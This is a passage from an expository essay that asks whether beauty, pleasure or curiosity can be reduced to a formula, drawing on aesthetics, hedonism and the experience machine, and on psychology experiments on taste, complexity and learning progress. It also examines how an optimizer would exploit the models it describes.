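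In "Categories of Art" (1970), the philosopher Kendall Walton imagined a society that has no painting but has an art form called *guernicas*. All guernicas have the colors and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica*, but their surfaces are molded like relief maps, some with rolling hills and others with jagged peaks. These people would see Picasso's own picture as a perfectly flat guernica, and Walton suggests that it would strike them as "cold, stark, lifeless," or perhaps as restful or dull (quoted in Futility Closet's *Modes of Expression*, 2020).

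Walton explains the difference by which features are *standard* for a category and which are *variable*. Standard features help make something a member of the category, while variable features differ between members.

| | Seen as a painting | Seen as a guernica |
|---|---|---|
| Flat surface | Standard, so viewers take it for granted | Variable, so viewers notice it |
| Colors and shapes | Variable, so viewers notice them | Standard, so viewers take them for granted |
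| Overall impression | Violent, dynamic, disturbing | Cold and lifeless, or serene |

This shows only that the picture would *seem* different. Walton adds that some ways of seeing a work are correct and others are mistaken, and that the artist's intentions and the categories of the artist's society help to decide which. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The aesthetic properties a work has are those it seems to have when people perceive it in the correct categories.
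2. Which categories are correct depends partly on the work's history.
3. Two objects can look exactly alike and have different histories.
4. Therefore two objects can look exactly alike and have different aesthetic properties.

A function can't return two different values for the same input. If the argument is sound, it rules out every formula that scores only the object, including Birkhoff's ratio, all the compression measures, and a neural network of any size whose only input is pixels. The argument also applies to forgeries. In *Aesthetic Properties*, a later defense of the argument, Walton notes that being a forgery can affect which categories are correct for a work, and therefore which aesthetic properties it has.

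Moderate formalists reply that some aesthetic properties, perhaps the elegance of an abstract pattern, depend on appearance alone. For the others, a designer can add the work's history to the inputs. On Walton's account, learning from examples may be the right method, because people come to see works in a category by encountering many others of the same kind. They then do it automatically, often without any factual knowledge of art history.

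The harder problem for an optimizer is that its own outputs may have no suitable history. In a 2025 paper, Savcic argues that pictures from the image generator AICAN lack the external facts needed to categorize them correctly. If so, a function that works for every painting in a museum may have no correct value for a picture a program has just made. A defender of the formula could answer that the program's designers, training pictures and audience also give its pictures a history.

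### Working out a judgment for oneself

Nguyen, in *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, argues that the value of appreciating art lies mainly in trying to reach a correct judgment, rather than in having one. If that is right, a machine that supplies a correct score leaves out the most valuable part.

Nguyen supports this with an invented museum visitor called Brandon, who always looks where the audio tour directs him and accepts each verdict only after he has seen the relevant quality for himself. His judgments are reliable, yet his aesthetic life seems poor because he never decides where to look or what to make of what he sees. Kate, another invented character, thinks carefully about every film she sees but sometimes condemns films she hasn't seen. She makes more mistakes than Brandon but seems to have a richer aesthetic life.

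Nguyen compares this to playing a board game. Players try to win, but two evenly matched spouses may agree not to read strategy guides because easy wins would spoil the game. In science, by contrast, people mainly want correct answers, so they happily defer to a doctor.

Unlike Kant's argument, this one assumes that there are correct judgments to aim at, since otherwise there would be nothing to work out. So it gives no reason to think a formula for beauty is impossible. But it implies that a machine serving people's aesthetic lives should score what people do with works as well as the works themselves. Compression progress partly does this, because it rewards learning, but Brandon would score the same for a pattern the audio tour explains as for one he discovers.

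Counting the things people like would be worse. Nguyen used to enjoy fast food, then traveled with a friend who knew more about eating well, came home to a small town, and no longer enjoyed the burgers there. Nguyen now liked fewer meals but thought life had improved in an important way. A program that maximized the number of meals Nguyen liked would have prevented the trip.

Philosophers have doubted that a formula for enjoyment is possible. A critic could say that such a formula would already include the pleasure of working things out, as it would any other pleasure, but this assumes that the formula can exist.

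### What pleasures have in common

Floating in a warm sea, finishing a crossword, listening to a sad song and hearing that a friend has recovered from an illness can all be pleasant. They don't seem to feel alike. The *heterogeneity objection* uses this against any formula for pleasure:

1. A formula for pleasure has to measure something that all pleasant experiences share.
2. Pleasant experiences share no single feeling.
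3. Therefore a formula for pleasure has nothing to measure.

The most common reply is that pleasant experiences can share an attitude rather than a feeling. According to *attitude theories*, an experience is pleasant when the person having it likes it for its own sake. Swimming in the sea feels different from solving a crossword, but the swimmer and the solver both like their experience in this way. In Edgeworth's sum, u(t) would then be how strongly the person likes the experience at time t.

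If an experience is pleasant because the person likes it, as an attitude theory holds, a formula for pleasure is still possible, but an optimizer might act differently. Suppose a woman hates the hum of her refrigerator. A machine could silence the refrigerator, or it could alter her brain so that she loves the hum. Both changes help under this theory, and the second could keep producing pleasure all day. Critics also object that the theory gets the order wrong, since people seem to like a warm bath because it is pleasant, rather than find it pleasant because they like it.

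Another reply is that pleasantness could be a dimension along which very different experiences vary, as loudness is for sounds. A violin and a drill sound nothing alike, but each has a volume.

The first premise is also doubtful for a learned function. A neural network can recognize chairs without finding one feature that all chairs share, and it might recognize pleasures the same way. If so, the variety among pleasures would rule out a short formula but not a long one.

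### The experience machine

In a thought experiment, Robert Nozick asked whether pleasure would be enough even if someone could measure and produce it perfectly. He described a machine that can give a person any experience, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while the person floats in a tank. In his 1989 version, the choice is for life, the user forgets having made it, and trustworthy beings from another galaxy run the machines for everyone. Nozick expected most people to refuse.

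The target is *hedonism about well-being*, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the most convincing version of the argument is an inference to the best explanation:

1. Most people would choose a real life over a more pleasant one in the machine.
2. The best explanation is that contact with reality is good for people in itself.
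3. Therefore hedonism about well-being is probably false.

Felipe De Brigard tested the second premise by reversing the scenario in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010). He asked undergraduates to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in a machine, and to choose whether to leave it. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54 percent chose reality when the scenario gave no details about their real lives. When their real selves were in a maximum-security prison, 13 percent did, and when they were millionaire artists in Monaco, 50 percent did. De Brigard attributed the results to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer what one already has.

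Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove this bias by asking participants to choose for a stranger called Boris, who had already spent half his life in a machine and had enjoyed that half much more. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, repeated the survey, except that Boris would be equally happy either way.

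| Scenario | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the machine, as in Nozick's original | 79 | 16% |
| Stay in it, real life not described | 24 | 46% |
| Stay in it, real life in prison | 24 | 87% |
| Stay in it, real life as a millionaire | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, machine much more pleasant | 82 | 54.5% |
| Boris, both lives equally pleasant | 81 | 10% |

The reversed results are weaker evidence for status quo bias than they look. With 24 people in a group, the margin of error on a figure near 50 percent is about plus or minus 20 points. If people simply preferred what they had, about as many should have stayed in the machine as had refused to enter it, but 46 percent stayed and 84 percent refused. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article gives only the 13 percent from the prison version, which makes the reversal look much larger.

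*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), a later set of slides, breaks down the 40-point gap between Nozick's original and the first Boris scenario. Removing distractions from the story accounted for 16 points, choosing for a stranger for 12, and giving Boris a life split between the two worlds for another 12. The slides also report that 42 percent of 140 people accepted a place in a machine in a cleaned-up version of Nozick's story. In a second survey, of 101 people, 68 percent accepted when all their friends and relatives had already entered machines of their own. People may therefore refuse the machine partly because they don't want to leave other people, and not only because they value reality.

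Rowland's survey seems to support Nozick, since 73 of 81 people chose the real life for Boris. The survey had no option for calling the lives equally good, although only one of the 73 gave that view when explaining their answer. *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) describes a deeper difficulty, which it calls a freebie. Someone who is 95 percent sure that only pleasure matters should still choose reality when doing so loses them no pleasure, because there is a 5 percent chance that reality adds something.

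Rowland argues that many people value both pleasure and reality but give pleasure more weight. That would explain why so many stay in the machine to avoid prison and so few choose it when it offers no extra happiness. It would also mean that even a perfect formula for pleasure leaves out something people care about. Weijers concludes more cautiously that the Boris scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter.

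These machines all simulate a varied life, so none closely resembles what an optimizer would build. Inglis described something closer in a 2021 study, asking participants at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being receives constant, heroin-like pleasure with no simulated world. Only 5.3 percent considered this a good future that people should try to achieve. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that some participants may have imagined the state as boring or disgusting, contrary to the description, and that a question about everyone invites moral judgments as well as judgments about well-being.

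### If pleasure is the only good

Hedonists have a serious answer to these arguments. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble starts from the *experience requirement*, the principle that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects that being's experience. If a man's friends mock him behind his back but always treat him kindly, and he never finds out, it is hard to say how his life goes worse for him, and hedonism explains why it doesn't.

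Hedonists can also explain why the machine repels people. Matthew Silverstein argues in *In Defense of Happiness* (2000) that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, including ones that seem to conflict with it. In ordinary life, people who lose touch with reality usually suffer for it, so people would learn to value reality even if only pleasure mattered. This explanation makes the surveys less damaging to hedonism but makes hedonism harder to test, since any preference for reality could count as a disguised preference for pleasure.

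If hedonism is true, a correct formula for pleasure would leave out nothing that makes a life good for the person living it. A universe of uniform bliss would then be a real optimum, and the 94.7 percent who didn't endorse Inglis's future would be wrong about how good it was for the beings in it. Hedonists still have reason to fear a program that maximizes smiles or an inaccurate brain measurement, since either can increase when pleasure doesn't.

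### No formula, or a very long one

A formula in the widest sense exists whenever the same inputs always have the same value. For example, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹⁰, possible black-and-white pictures on a grid of 100 by 100 pixels. If each picture, as one viewer would see it in one setting, is either graceful or not, then a table with one entry per picture is a formula for grace. The table would be far too large for anyone to write down.

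To show that no formula exists, someone would need two cases that are identical in every respect, including the object, its history and its audience, but differ in beauty. Sibley and Walton don't claim that this is possible. Both hold that aesthetic qualities depend on other facts, and Walton includes historical facts among them. Of the arguments about beauty, only incommensurability would rule out a scoring function of any length, by showing that a single number can't represent beauty.

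The formula may also be much shorter than the table. At Schmidhuber's rate of about 100,000 bits per second, 80 years of sensory input comes to about 250 trillion bits. If that were enough to describe everything relevant in a viewer's brain, a program of roughly that length could reproduce the viewer's opinion of every picture. It would still be far longer than Birkhoff's rules, and it would capture only one person's taste. Kant would not have accepted that as the measure of beauty. Some AI safety researchers believe that human values in general have no short description, a thesis called the complexity of value.

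If no single number can represent beauty, more data won't help, and a designer should stop trying to maximize one. If the right formula exists but is very long, more ratings can bring a learned scorer closer to it. Even then, people can rate only a tiny fraction of the 10³⁰¹⁰ pictures, and the picture with the highest score will almost certainly be one nobody has rated.

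## Experiments on what people find beautiful

Birkhoff compared his measure with his own sense of beauty and reported good agreement. R. C. Davis (1936), J. G. Beebe-Center and C. C. Pratt (1937), and Wilson (1939) tested it against other people's tastes. According to Hübner and Ufken's *On the beauty of vases*, these studies and a 1968 review by McWhinnie found little support for the measure.

A defender of Birkhoff could reply that preferring a shape is different from judging how well ordered it is for the attention it demands. Someone might agree that a square is more harmonious than a lopsided star and still prefer the star. On this view, the measure could still hold as a theory of formal beauty, but a designer who wants to please people would need to know what they prefer.

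### Twenty-five vases

Hübner and Ufken, psychologists at the University of Konstanz, tested the vase formula in 2023. They drew 25 symmetrical outlines by combining five widths with five degrees of curvature. Sixty people, mostly students, rated each outline online from "I do not like it" to "I like it very much." Hübner and Ufken treated these ratings of liking as ratings of beauty, so a defender of Birkhoff could make the same reply.

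Birkhoff measured a vase's complexity by counting the points where its outline ends, runs vertically, turns a corner or starts to curve the other way. He measured its order by counting the independent ratios of 1:1 or 1:2 between the distances separating those points. One of the Konstanz vases has ten such points and five such ratios, so M, its order divided by its complexity, is 5/10 = 0.5.

| What predicts the average rating | Correlation | Share of variance explained |
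|---|---|---|
| Birkhoff's M | 0.20 | 4% |
| M with partial credit for near misses | 0.48 | 23% |
| Curves fitted to width and curvature | 0.98 | 96% |

With only 25 vases, a correlation of 0.20 is indistinguishable from zero. M did badly partly because it gave the vases only two different scores. A vase earns a point for a ratio of 1:2 but nothing for a ratio a few percent off, although nobody would notice the difference. Tomáš Staudek had earlier proposed giving partial credit to ratios within ten percent of the ideal, and this improved the prediction.

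The 96 percent is weak evidence that the formula would work on new vases, because Hübner and Ufken fitted its eight terms to the same 25 averages it explained and didn't test it on others. The fit does show that the ratings followed a smooth pattern. People liked moderate curves best. The ratio they preferred between the narrowest point and the widest ranged from 0.34 to 0.47 depending on the vase's width, whereas Birkhoff's rules implied 0.5.

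The vase with by far the lowest rating had a neck less than 5 pixels wide on an outline 300 pixels tall. Hübner and Ufken suggest that it looked fragile and unable to hold more than one flower. If so, people were judging the drawing partly by how well the vase would work as a container, which Birkhoff's score does not measure.

### Does liking peak at middling complexity?

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed in 1971 that people are indifferent to very simple things, like things more as they get more complex, and then like them less once they become too complex. A graph of liking against complexity would be an upside-down U. If so, a designer writing a formula would only have to find the level of complexity people like most.

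Many experiments support Berlyne. The review *Order, Complexity, and Aesthetic Appreciation* (Van Geert and Wagemans, 2018) lists studies of music, random shapes and drawings of house fronts. The survey in *Beauty and structural complexity* used computer-generated random images, which have no subject or famous maker to influence anyone. Many people sorted the images by preference, and they preferred those of intermediate entropy.

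Other experiments gave different curves. Van Geert and Wagemans cite studies in which liking for snowflakes and for textures rose with complexity. Phillips, Norman and Beers (2010), in *Fechner's Aesthetics Revisited*, found the opposite of Berlyne's pattern. They generated sets of ten smooth, solid shapes, ranging from nearly spherical to covered in lumps and hollows, and asked 200 people to pick the most attractive shape in a set. The two most complex shapes won the most votes, followed by the simplest.

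Phillips and colleagues also calculated a version of Birkhoff's ratio, counting a shape as more orderly the more evenly its surface faces in all directions, as a ball's does. The ratio accounted for the votes for the simplest shape but not the votes for complex shapes. Some people said the shapes reminded them of hearts, faces or parts of the body, which are associations that Birkhoff excluded. The experiment recorded only favorites, so a middling shape that everyone ranked second would have received no votes.

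"Complexity" also means different things in different studies. Nadal, Munar and colleagues investigated this in *Visual Complexity and Beauty Appreciation* (2010), using 120 pictures and 94 participants. According to Van Geert and Wagemans, the study found preliminary signs of three separate patterns. Liking rose with the number and variety of elements, tended to fall as their arrangement became harder to grasp, and peaked at a moderate amount of asymmetry. A formula with a single term for complexity would not distinguish these patterns.

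Averaging can even create a peak that no individual has. Preferences for *fractal dimension*, a number between 1 and 2 that is higher for more intricate images, usually peak between 1.3 and 1.5. But Van Geert and Wagemans describe subgroups whose liking only rises or only falls as fractal dimension increases. An invented example shows how averaging two such people can produce a peak.

| | Simple | Medium | Complex |
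|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's rating | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Ben's rating | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Average | 3.5 | 5 | 3.5 |

An optimizer that has to choose one picture for both Ana and Ben should choose the moderately complex one, which is neither person's favorite. If it can show them different pictures, it should show Ana the simple one and Ben the complex one.

### Ease of processing

A rival explanation is *processing fluency*, the ease with which someone takes in an object. People tend to like things that are easy to process, typical of their kind or already familiar.

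*Less is more*, a 2025 study, estimates this effort as energy, based on how much activity each of 4,914 images would cause in a neural network trained to recognize objects. The network stands in for the human visual system. The study compares these estimates with ratings from 1,118 people of how much they enjoyed looking at the images. Images with lower estimated energy were better liked. However, people rated enjoyment rather than beauty, and the energy was estimated for a network rather than a brain. An optimizer that minimized this energy would also return a blank white sheet, the example Machado and Cardoso had used in their reply to Minsky.

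In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Fluency-Based Aesthetics*, Graf and Landwehr try to explain why people also like difficult things. In their account, people first react to an object automatically, with pleasure or displeasure. If they have a reason to look further, they consider it more deliberately and can end up interested, bored or confused. A white sheet would please them at the automatic stage and then become boring.

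### How far people agree

If everyone had the same taste, researchers could hope to find one formula for it. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, measured how much people's tastes agree. In Vienna, 95 women rated 100 abstract artworks for liking and 100 male faces for attractiveness, then rated them again a week later. About half of them gave their own opinion, and the others estimated what people in general would say.

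The repetition makes it possible to separate disagreement from carelessness. If Eva gives a painting a higher rating than other women do, and does so again a week later, the difference belongs to her private taste. If it disappears, it was probably noise. Leder and colleagues calculate a *beholder index*:

index = private variance / (private variance + shared variance)

Among women who gave their own opinion, the index of private taste was 0.74 for the artworks and 0.36 for the faces. A second version of the index also counts a person's general tendency to give high or low ratings as private taste, which raises the figures to 0.79 and 0.44. Leder and colleagues put private taste at about 75 percent for abstract art and 40 percent for faces.

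How much of taste is shared and how much is individual depends on what people judge. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* reports that opinions of voices differ greatly, and that the shared part of face ratings depends on how varied the faces are. People will agree more about a set that includes both film stars and very plain faces than about a set of film stars alone. *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment* concludes from several studies that individual taste commonly accounts for at least half the variance in aesthetic judgments.

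Averaging hides this disagreement. The average ratings of the artworks had a reliability of 0.92, where 1 is perfect, even though two women's ratings typically correlated at only about 0.2. With enough raters, the average becomes stable whether or not it resembles anyone's taste.

### The limit for a universal formula

A universal formula gives each picture the same score for everyone, so at best it can capture the shared part of taste. Leder and colleagues report variances that show how much it would have to miss. The table breaks down the differences among one woman's ratings of a set of pictures and shows what they imply for such a formula.

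| | Abstract art | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 18.7% | 50.4% |
| Private taste | 54.5% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 26.8% | 20.6% |
| Highest possible correlation, universal formula | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Highest possible correlation, personal formula | 0.86 | 0.89 |

Each limit is the square root of the share of variance that the formula can capture. For abstract art, the universal limit is √0.187, or 0.43. A personal formula can also use private taste, so its limit is √(0.187 + 0.545), or 0.86. More data or computing power would not raise the universal limit for this group and these artworks. The women were all young and mostly psychology students at one university, so a more varied public would probably agree even less.

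Suppose tastes follow a bell curve and a program has to choose which of 100 abstract artworks to show people. If it shows everyone the one with the highest shared appeal, they will like it about 1.7 points more than an average artwork on the seven-point scale. If it shows each person their own favorite, the gain is about 3.4 points. For faces the gains are 2.7 and 3.4, so knowing each person's taste matters much less.

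Machines are good at predicting a group's average beauty ratings. In *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025) studied 180 neural networks for vision, most of which had never learned anything about human feelings. For each network, they fitted a simple equation that predicted ratings from its internal activity, then tested the equation on images left out of the fitting. For the 72 networks trained to recognize objects, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.75 with people's average beauty ratings in a set of 900 photographs, and 0.67 in another set of 562 images. In the smaller set, the typical network predicted the group average better than any individual person's ratings did.

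Such a network is closer to the group's average than a person is, but that doesn't mean it has better taste. In that smaller set, an individual's ratings had an average correlation of 0.46 with those of everyone else, so people would often disagree with even a perfect prediction of the average. Luo and colleagues point out that such accuracy also doesn't explain what attention, emotion and memory contribute to the judgments.

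People agree more about some kinds of film than about others. In *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content*, equations fitted to a group's average moment-to-moment ratings also predicted the ratings of viewers left out of the fitting. The equations worked considerably better for *Home*, a documentary of landscapes seen from the air, than for *Loving Vincent*, which is animated with oil paintings.

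### Tastes that change

A formula for one person's taste would also have to change as that taste changes. Pugach, Leder and Graham (2017), in *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?*, asked 76 people aged 3 to 99 to rank the eight pictures in each of four sets from least to most favorite, and to do it again two weeks later. The sets contained painted or photographed faces or landscapes.

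| Group | Average change in a picture's rank |
|---|---|
| Ages 3 to 6 | 2.06 |
| Ages 7 to 9 | 1.20 |
| Ages 11 to 16 | 1.32 |
| Undergraduates | 1.07 |
| Adults of about 30 to 60 | 1.21 |
| Older adults, average age 74 | 1.69 |
| Two random orders | 2.63 |

Even the undergraduates, who were the most consistent, moved each picture by about one place. Some of these changes must be noise, since a person who likes two landscapes equally has to put one first. People don't seem to stay consistent by remembering the earlier order. Pugach and colleagues cite studies in which people with Alzheimer's disease remembered the pictures much less well than healthy people of the same age, but were about as consistent for most kinds of picture.

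Experience can also change a judgment in a predictable direction. Carbon (2023), in *About the Need for a More Adequate Way to Get an Understanding*, describes an experiment with two versions of the *Mona Lisa*. Most people know the one in the Louvre, with its yellowed varnish, and tend to dislike the brighter copy in the Prado in Madrid. After studying the Prado copy for ten minutes, participants judged blends of the two artistically better the more they resembled that copy. Those who studied the Louvre version showed the reverse pattern. Both groups judged the same images, so a formula that scored only the image would be wrong about at least one group.

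### Brielmann and Dayan's model

The psychologist Aenne Brielmann and the neuroscientist Peter Dayan have proposed a formula that predicts such changes. Their 2021 paper, *A computational model of aesthetic value*, starts from the idea that the brain needs to perceive and predict the world well. In their model, an experience is valuable if the brain can process it easily now, or if it prepares the brain to process what comes later. They published the full theory in 2022.

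The observer has an internal model X of what the world tends to look and sound like. In the simple version, each feature of an object, such as the tempo of a song, is a number, and the observer expects its values to follow a bell curve around an average μ. The theory has four parts.

1. **Ease.** The immediate reward r is the logarithm of the probability that X assigns to the object. For one feature with the value s, this is r = k − (s − μ)²/2, where k is a constant and distances are in units of the spread the observer expects. Typical objects are easy, and ease falls with the square of the distance.
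2. **Learning.** Each experience pulls the observer's average toward the object: new μ = μ + α(s − μ), where α is the learning rate.
3. **The value of being prepared.** The observer also has a long-term expectation, p, of what it will encounter in the future. The value of its current state is V = K − KL(p, X), where K is a constant and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average extra surprise from using X when objects really follow p. If p has the same spread as X and an average of m, then V = K − (m − μ)²/2.
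4. **The total.** Aesthetic value is a weighted sum of r and the change in V that the experience causes.

The ease term resembles Schmidhuber's definition of beauty, because an object that the observer finds probable also takes few bits to store. The change in V resembles compression progress, but it rewards only what helps with the future the observer expects, whereas Schmidhuber's reward counts bits saved on the past. Yudkowsky's encryption device therefore earns almost no reward from the change in V, because a key that unlocks a gigabyte of old data doesn't help with the next gigabyte, which will have a different key.

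### Familiarity and boredom

People usually like a thing more after encountering it a few times, which psychologists call the *mere-exposure effect*, but after enough encounters they like it less. The model can reproduce this rise and fall. Suppose a listener is used to songs with a tempo of 0 on some scale, expects to hear songs averaging 9, and keeps hearing a song at 8. Each hearing moves the tempo the listener is used to halfway towards 8. Suppose also that both of the model's constants are zero and that ease and learning have equal weight.

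| Hearing | Listener's average beforehand | Ease | Gain in preparedness | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −32 | 28 | −4 |
| Second | 4 | −8 | 8 | 0 |
| Third | 6 | −2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Fourth | 7 | −0.5 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Fifth | 7.5 | −0.13 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Sixth | 7.75 | −0.03 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The song is strange at first, and its strangeness outweighs what the listener learns from it. By the third hearing it is fairly easy, and the listener is still learning from it. After that it gets even easier, but there is little left to learn, so its value gradually falls toward zero.

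Brielmann and Dayan identify this decline with boredom. *Developing a comprehensive model of aesthetic choice* (2023), the final report on a project funded by the German Research Foundation (DFG), states that the model accounts for the exact shape of the mere-exposure effect. The model also fits earlier data on how repeated viewing changes the perceived beauty of simple, complex, symmetrical and asymmetrical patterns. Fits to existing curves are fairly weak evidence, since a model with adjustable weights and learning rates can produce many curves.

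In a newer, more demanding experiment, Brielmann, Dayan and their student Max Berentelg had 59 people rate 55 pictures of dogs, which a program had made by blending images together. The model's features were the activity each picture caused in a neural network for recognizing images. The model's values had a median correlation of 0.65 with a person's ratings, compared with 0.01 for the average ratings of other people. A universal formula would have been useless here, because people had almost no shared taste in these pictures.

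The comparison is a little unfair to the other people, since the model's settings came from the person's own ratings. The model explained 17 percent more of the variance when it processed the pictures in the order the person had seen them than in random orders. This is a better sign that learning matters, because the order wouldn't affect predictions based on a fixed list of likes and dislikes.

That effect may depend on how similar the pictures are. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* finds that presentation order did not affect ratings of a varied set of images, and that earlier images influenced later ratings only when the images resembled one another. Blended dogs are an extreme case of resemblance, so the effect may be small in a gallery that hangs a portrait beside a seascape.

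Viewing time is another problem for the model. In the model, people learn more the longer they look, so ease and boredom should both grow. But *Beauty at a glance* reports that the pleasure people took in an image reached the same level whether they saw it for 1 second or 30. Either the two effects happened to cancel out, or people learn too slowly from a single image for the effects to be noticeable within 30 seconds.

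### The stream that would score highest

A program that maximized this formula would choose a whole sequence of experiences. Over a lifetime, the gains in preparedness add up to the final V minus the initial V, because the intermediate values cancel, as they did for free energy. For the listener who starts at 0 and expects a future at 9, these gains can total at most 9²/2, or 40.5. Ease is at most zero in this example, so the whole formula can't total more than 40.5 either. A program can get close to that only by teaching the listener without ever playing anything that sounds strange.

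| Sequence of songs | Total ease | Total gain in preparedness | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0, which the listener already knows | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 9, from the beginning | −54 | 40.5 | −13.5 |
| Whichever song scores highest next | −18 | 40.5 | 22.5 |
| Always 0.1 beyond the listener's average | −0.9 | 40.5 | 39.6 |

A program that looks only one song ahead chooses sensibly at first. It starts with a song at 3.6, which is new but not too new, and keeps choosing songs 40 percent of the way from the listener's current average to 9. At any given time, a listener gets the most value from a song that is moderately different from what is familiar. This is Berlyne's peak, but it moves as the listener learns.

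A program that plans further ahead does better with steps too small for the listener to notice. It needs 180 songs to reach 9, and hardly any of them would sound new.

Every sequence that reaches 9 then continues in the same way. The listener's expectations now match the future exactly, so a song at any other tempo would be harder to process and would leave the listener less prepared. The best policy is therefore to play the perfectly average song forever. Boredom does not prevent this, because in the simple model boredom is only the end of the reward for learning. The average song stays at maximum ease and never becomes unpleasant. The formula has no term for the displeasure real listeners would feel at so much repetition.

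A more realistic observer would also learn how much songs vary. Repetition would then score even higher, because the bell curve becomes taller as it narrows. Each time the expected spread halves, the logarithm in the ease term rises by about 0.7, with no upper limit.

The simple model also assumes that the listener's long-term expectation stays fixed. A machine that could change it might persuade the listener to expect songs at 9 in the long term, lead them there in tiny steps, then persuade them to expect songs at 0 and lead them back. Each trip would earn almost 40.5 points, unless the formula also subtracted the loss in preparedness whenever the listener's expectations changed.

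## Experiments on interest and pleasure

In Schmidhuber's theory, static is boring because nobody can learn anything from it, however surprising it is. This is hard to test on people because whatever they are learning about usually surprises them too, so a good test has to include surprises they can't learn from.

### Infants and hidden toys

In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) recorded when babies lost interest. They showed 42 infants, aged seven or eight months, animated boxes that kept opening and closing. Each box had its own toy, which appeared with a fixed probability. An eye tracker stopped the sequence when a baby had looked away from the screen for one second.

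Kidd and colleagues measured surprise by imagining an ideal observer who starts with no idea how often the toy will appear and learns by counting. After seeing the toy four times in a row, this observer gives it a 5/6 probability of appearing again. Another appearance would then carry log₂(6/5), or 0.26 bits of surprise, and an empty box would carry log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits.

The babies were most likely to look away from very predictable or very surprising events, and least likely to look away at about 1.25 bits of surprise, which means an event with a probability of 42 percent. The effect was small and barely passed the usual test of significance. An event one standard deviation more or less surprising than average raised the chance of looking away by about 5 percent. In a second experiment, 30 infants watched three boxes with a different toy in each, and the corresponding increase was 31 percent.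 It was 43 percent when the ideal observer also took into account which toy had just appeared.

A camera can detect when someone looks away, so a machine could use this signal even with a baby. But the toys in the first experiment appeared at random. Once a baby had a rough idea of how often a toy appeared, there was nothing more to learn about it. A program that aimed for 1.25 bits of surprise could come close with a loaded die. A die with three outcomes, at probabilities of 65, 25 and 10 percent, gives an average of 1.24 bits per throw for as long as anyone keeps throwing it.

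The best level also varies with the child and what the child is looking at. *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes* (2026) used the number of edges in a scene as a rough measure of complexity. The number of edges affected how long older infants looked, but not younger infants or toddlers. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* suggests that the best level also changes as people gain experience. A program with a fixed target would therefore soon show people things they had outgrown.

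### Choosing what to learn

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, gave 382 adults four tasks, one of which nobody could learn. Each task had its own family of cartoon monsters. Participants guessed which of two foods a monster would eat, then saw whether they were right. After practicing on each family, they made 250 more guesses, choosing which family to guess about each time.

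The researchers told about half of them to learn as much as possible about all four families for a test. The others could choose however they liked.

| What decides a monster's food | Share of guesses, told to learn | Share of guesses, free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| The only feature that varies | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| One of two features that vary | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features in combination | 23.2% | 22.2% |
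| Chance | 36.9% | 23.4% |

People who were trying to learn for a test spent the most time on the family of random monsters, which had no rule to learn. A program that measured interest by time spent would wrongly rate that family as the most interesting to them. The free choosers did not favor the random family, but many stayed with the easiest one. Only 52 of the 186 free choosers mastered all three learnable rules, compared with 88 of the 196 people who expected a test.

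Ten and colleagues then tried to predict each person's choices with a formula for how attractive a family was at that moment:

attraction = a × recent score + b × learning progress

The recent score is the share of correct guesses in the last 15 with that family. Learning progress is how much the score improved between the earlier and later parts of those 15 guesses. The weights a and b differ from person to person. Leaving out 17 people who mastered nothing, this formula predicted choices better than either term alone for 71 percent of the people preparing for a test and 74 percent of those who chose freely.

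People whose choices mainly followed progress also learned more. About 64 percent of them mastered all three rules, compared with 35 percent of those who mainly sought low scores. However, the average weight on progress was close to zero in both groups and varied widely between people, so many participants must have moved away from families where they were improving. The experiment shows that progress influences choices, but gives little support to the idea that everyone seeks it.

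Fifteen guesses are also too few to measure progress accurately. If someone guesses at random and a program compares the first seven guesses with the last eight, the two scores will typically differ by about 26 percentage points through luck alone. Over a longer period these gains and losses cancel, but a program that picked whatever showed the most progress at the moment would often pick something because of a lucky streak.

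Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that the usual formula can be improved by ignoring the sign of the change in score. This makes sense if a falling score means the rules have changed and there is something new to learn. But with only 15 guesses, it would make the random family always look worthwhile, because luck would change the score by about 20 points on average.

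Other experiments support a link between curiosity and learning. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let people move between environments with learnable but noisy sequences. People stayed longer where they were making more progress. They chose their next environment partly by how much progress they expected there, but also chose environments that looked new. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) reports that the effort people expect to need to find an answer does not affect their curiosity. *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (2025) connects infants' curiosity with their abilities in early childhood.

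Improvement on a test is the best substitute for human compression progress among the signals in these experiments. A machine can calculate it from right and wrong answers. But an optimizer would produce endless new monster families with one-feature rules, because those give the largest improvement in the shortest time. People would go from 50 percent correct to nearly 100 percent on each family within minutes, even though none of the families would be worth knowing about.

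### Surprise and uncertainty in music

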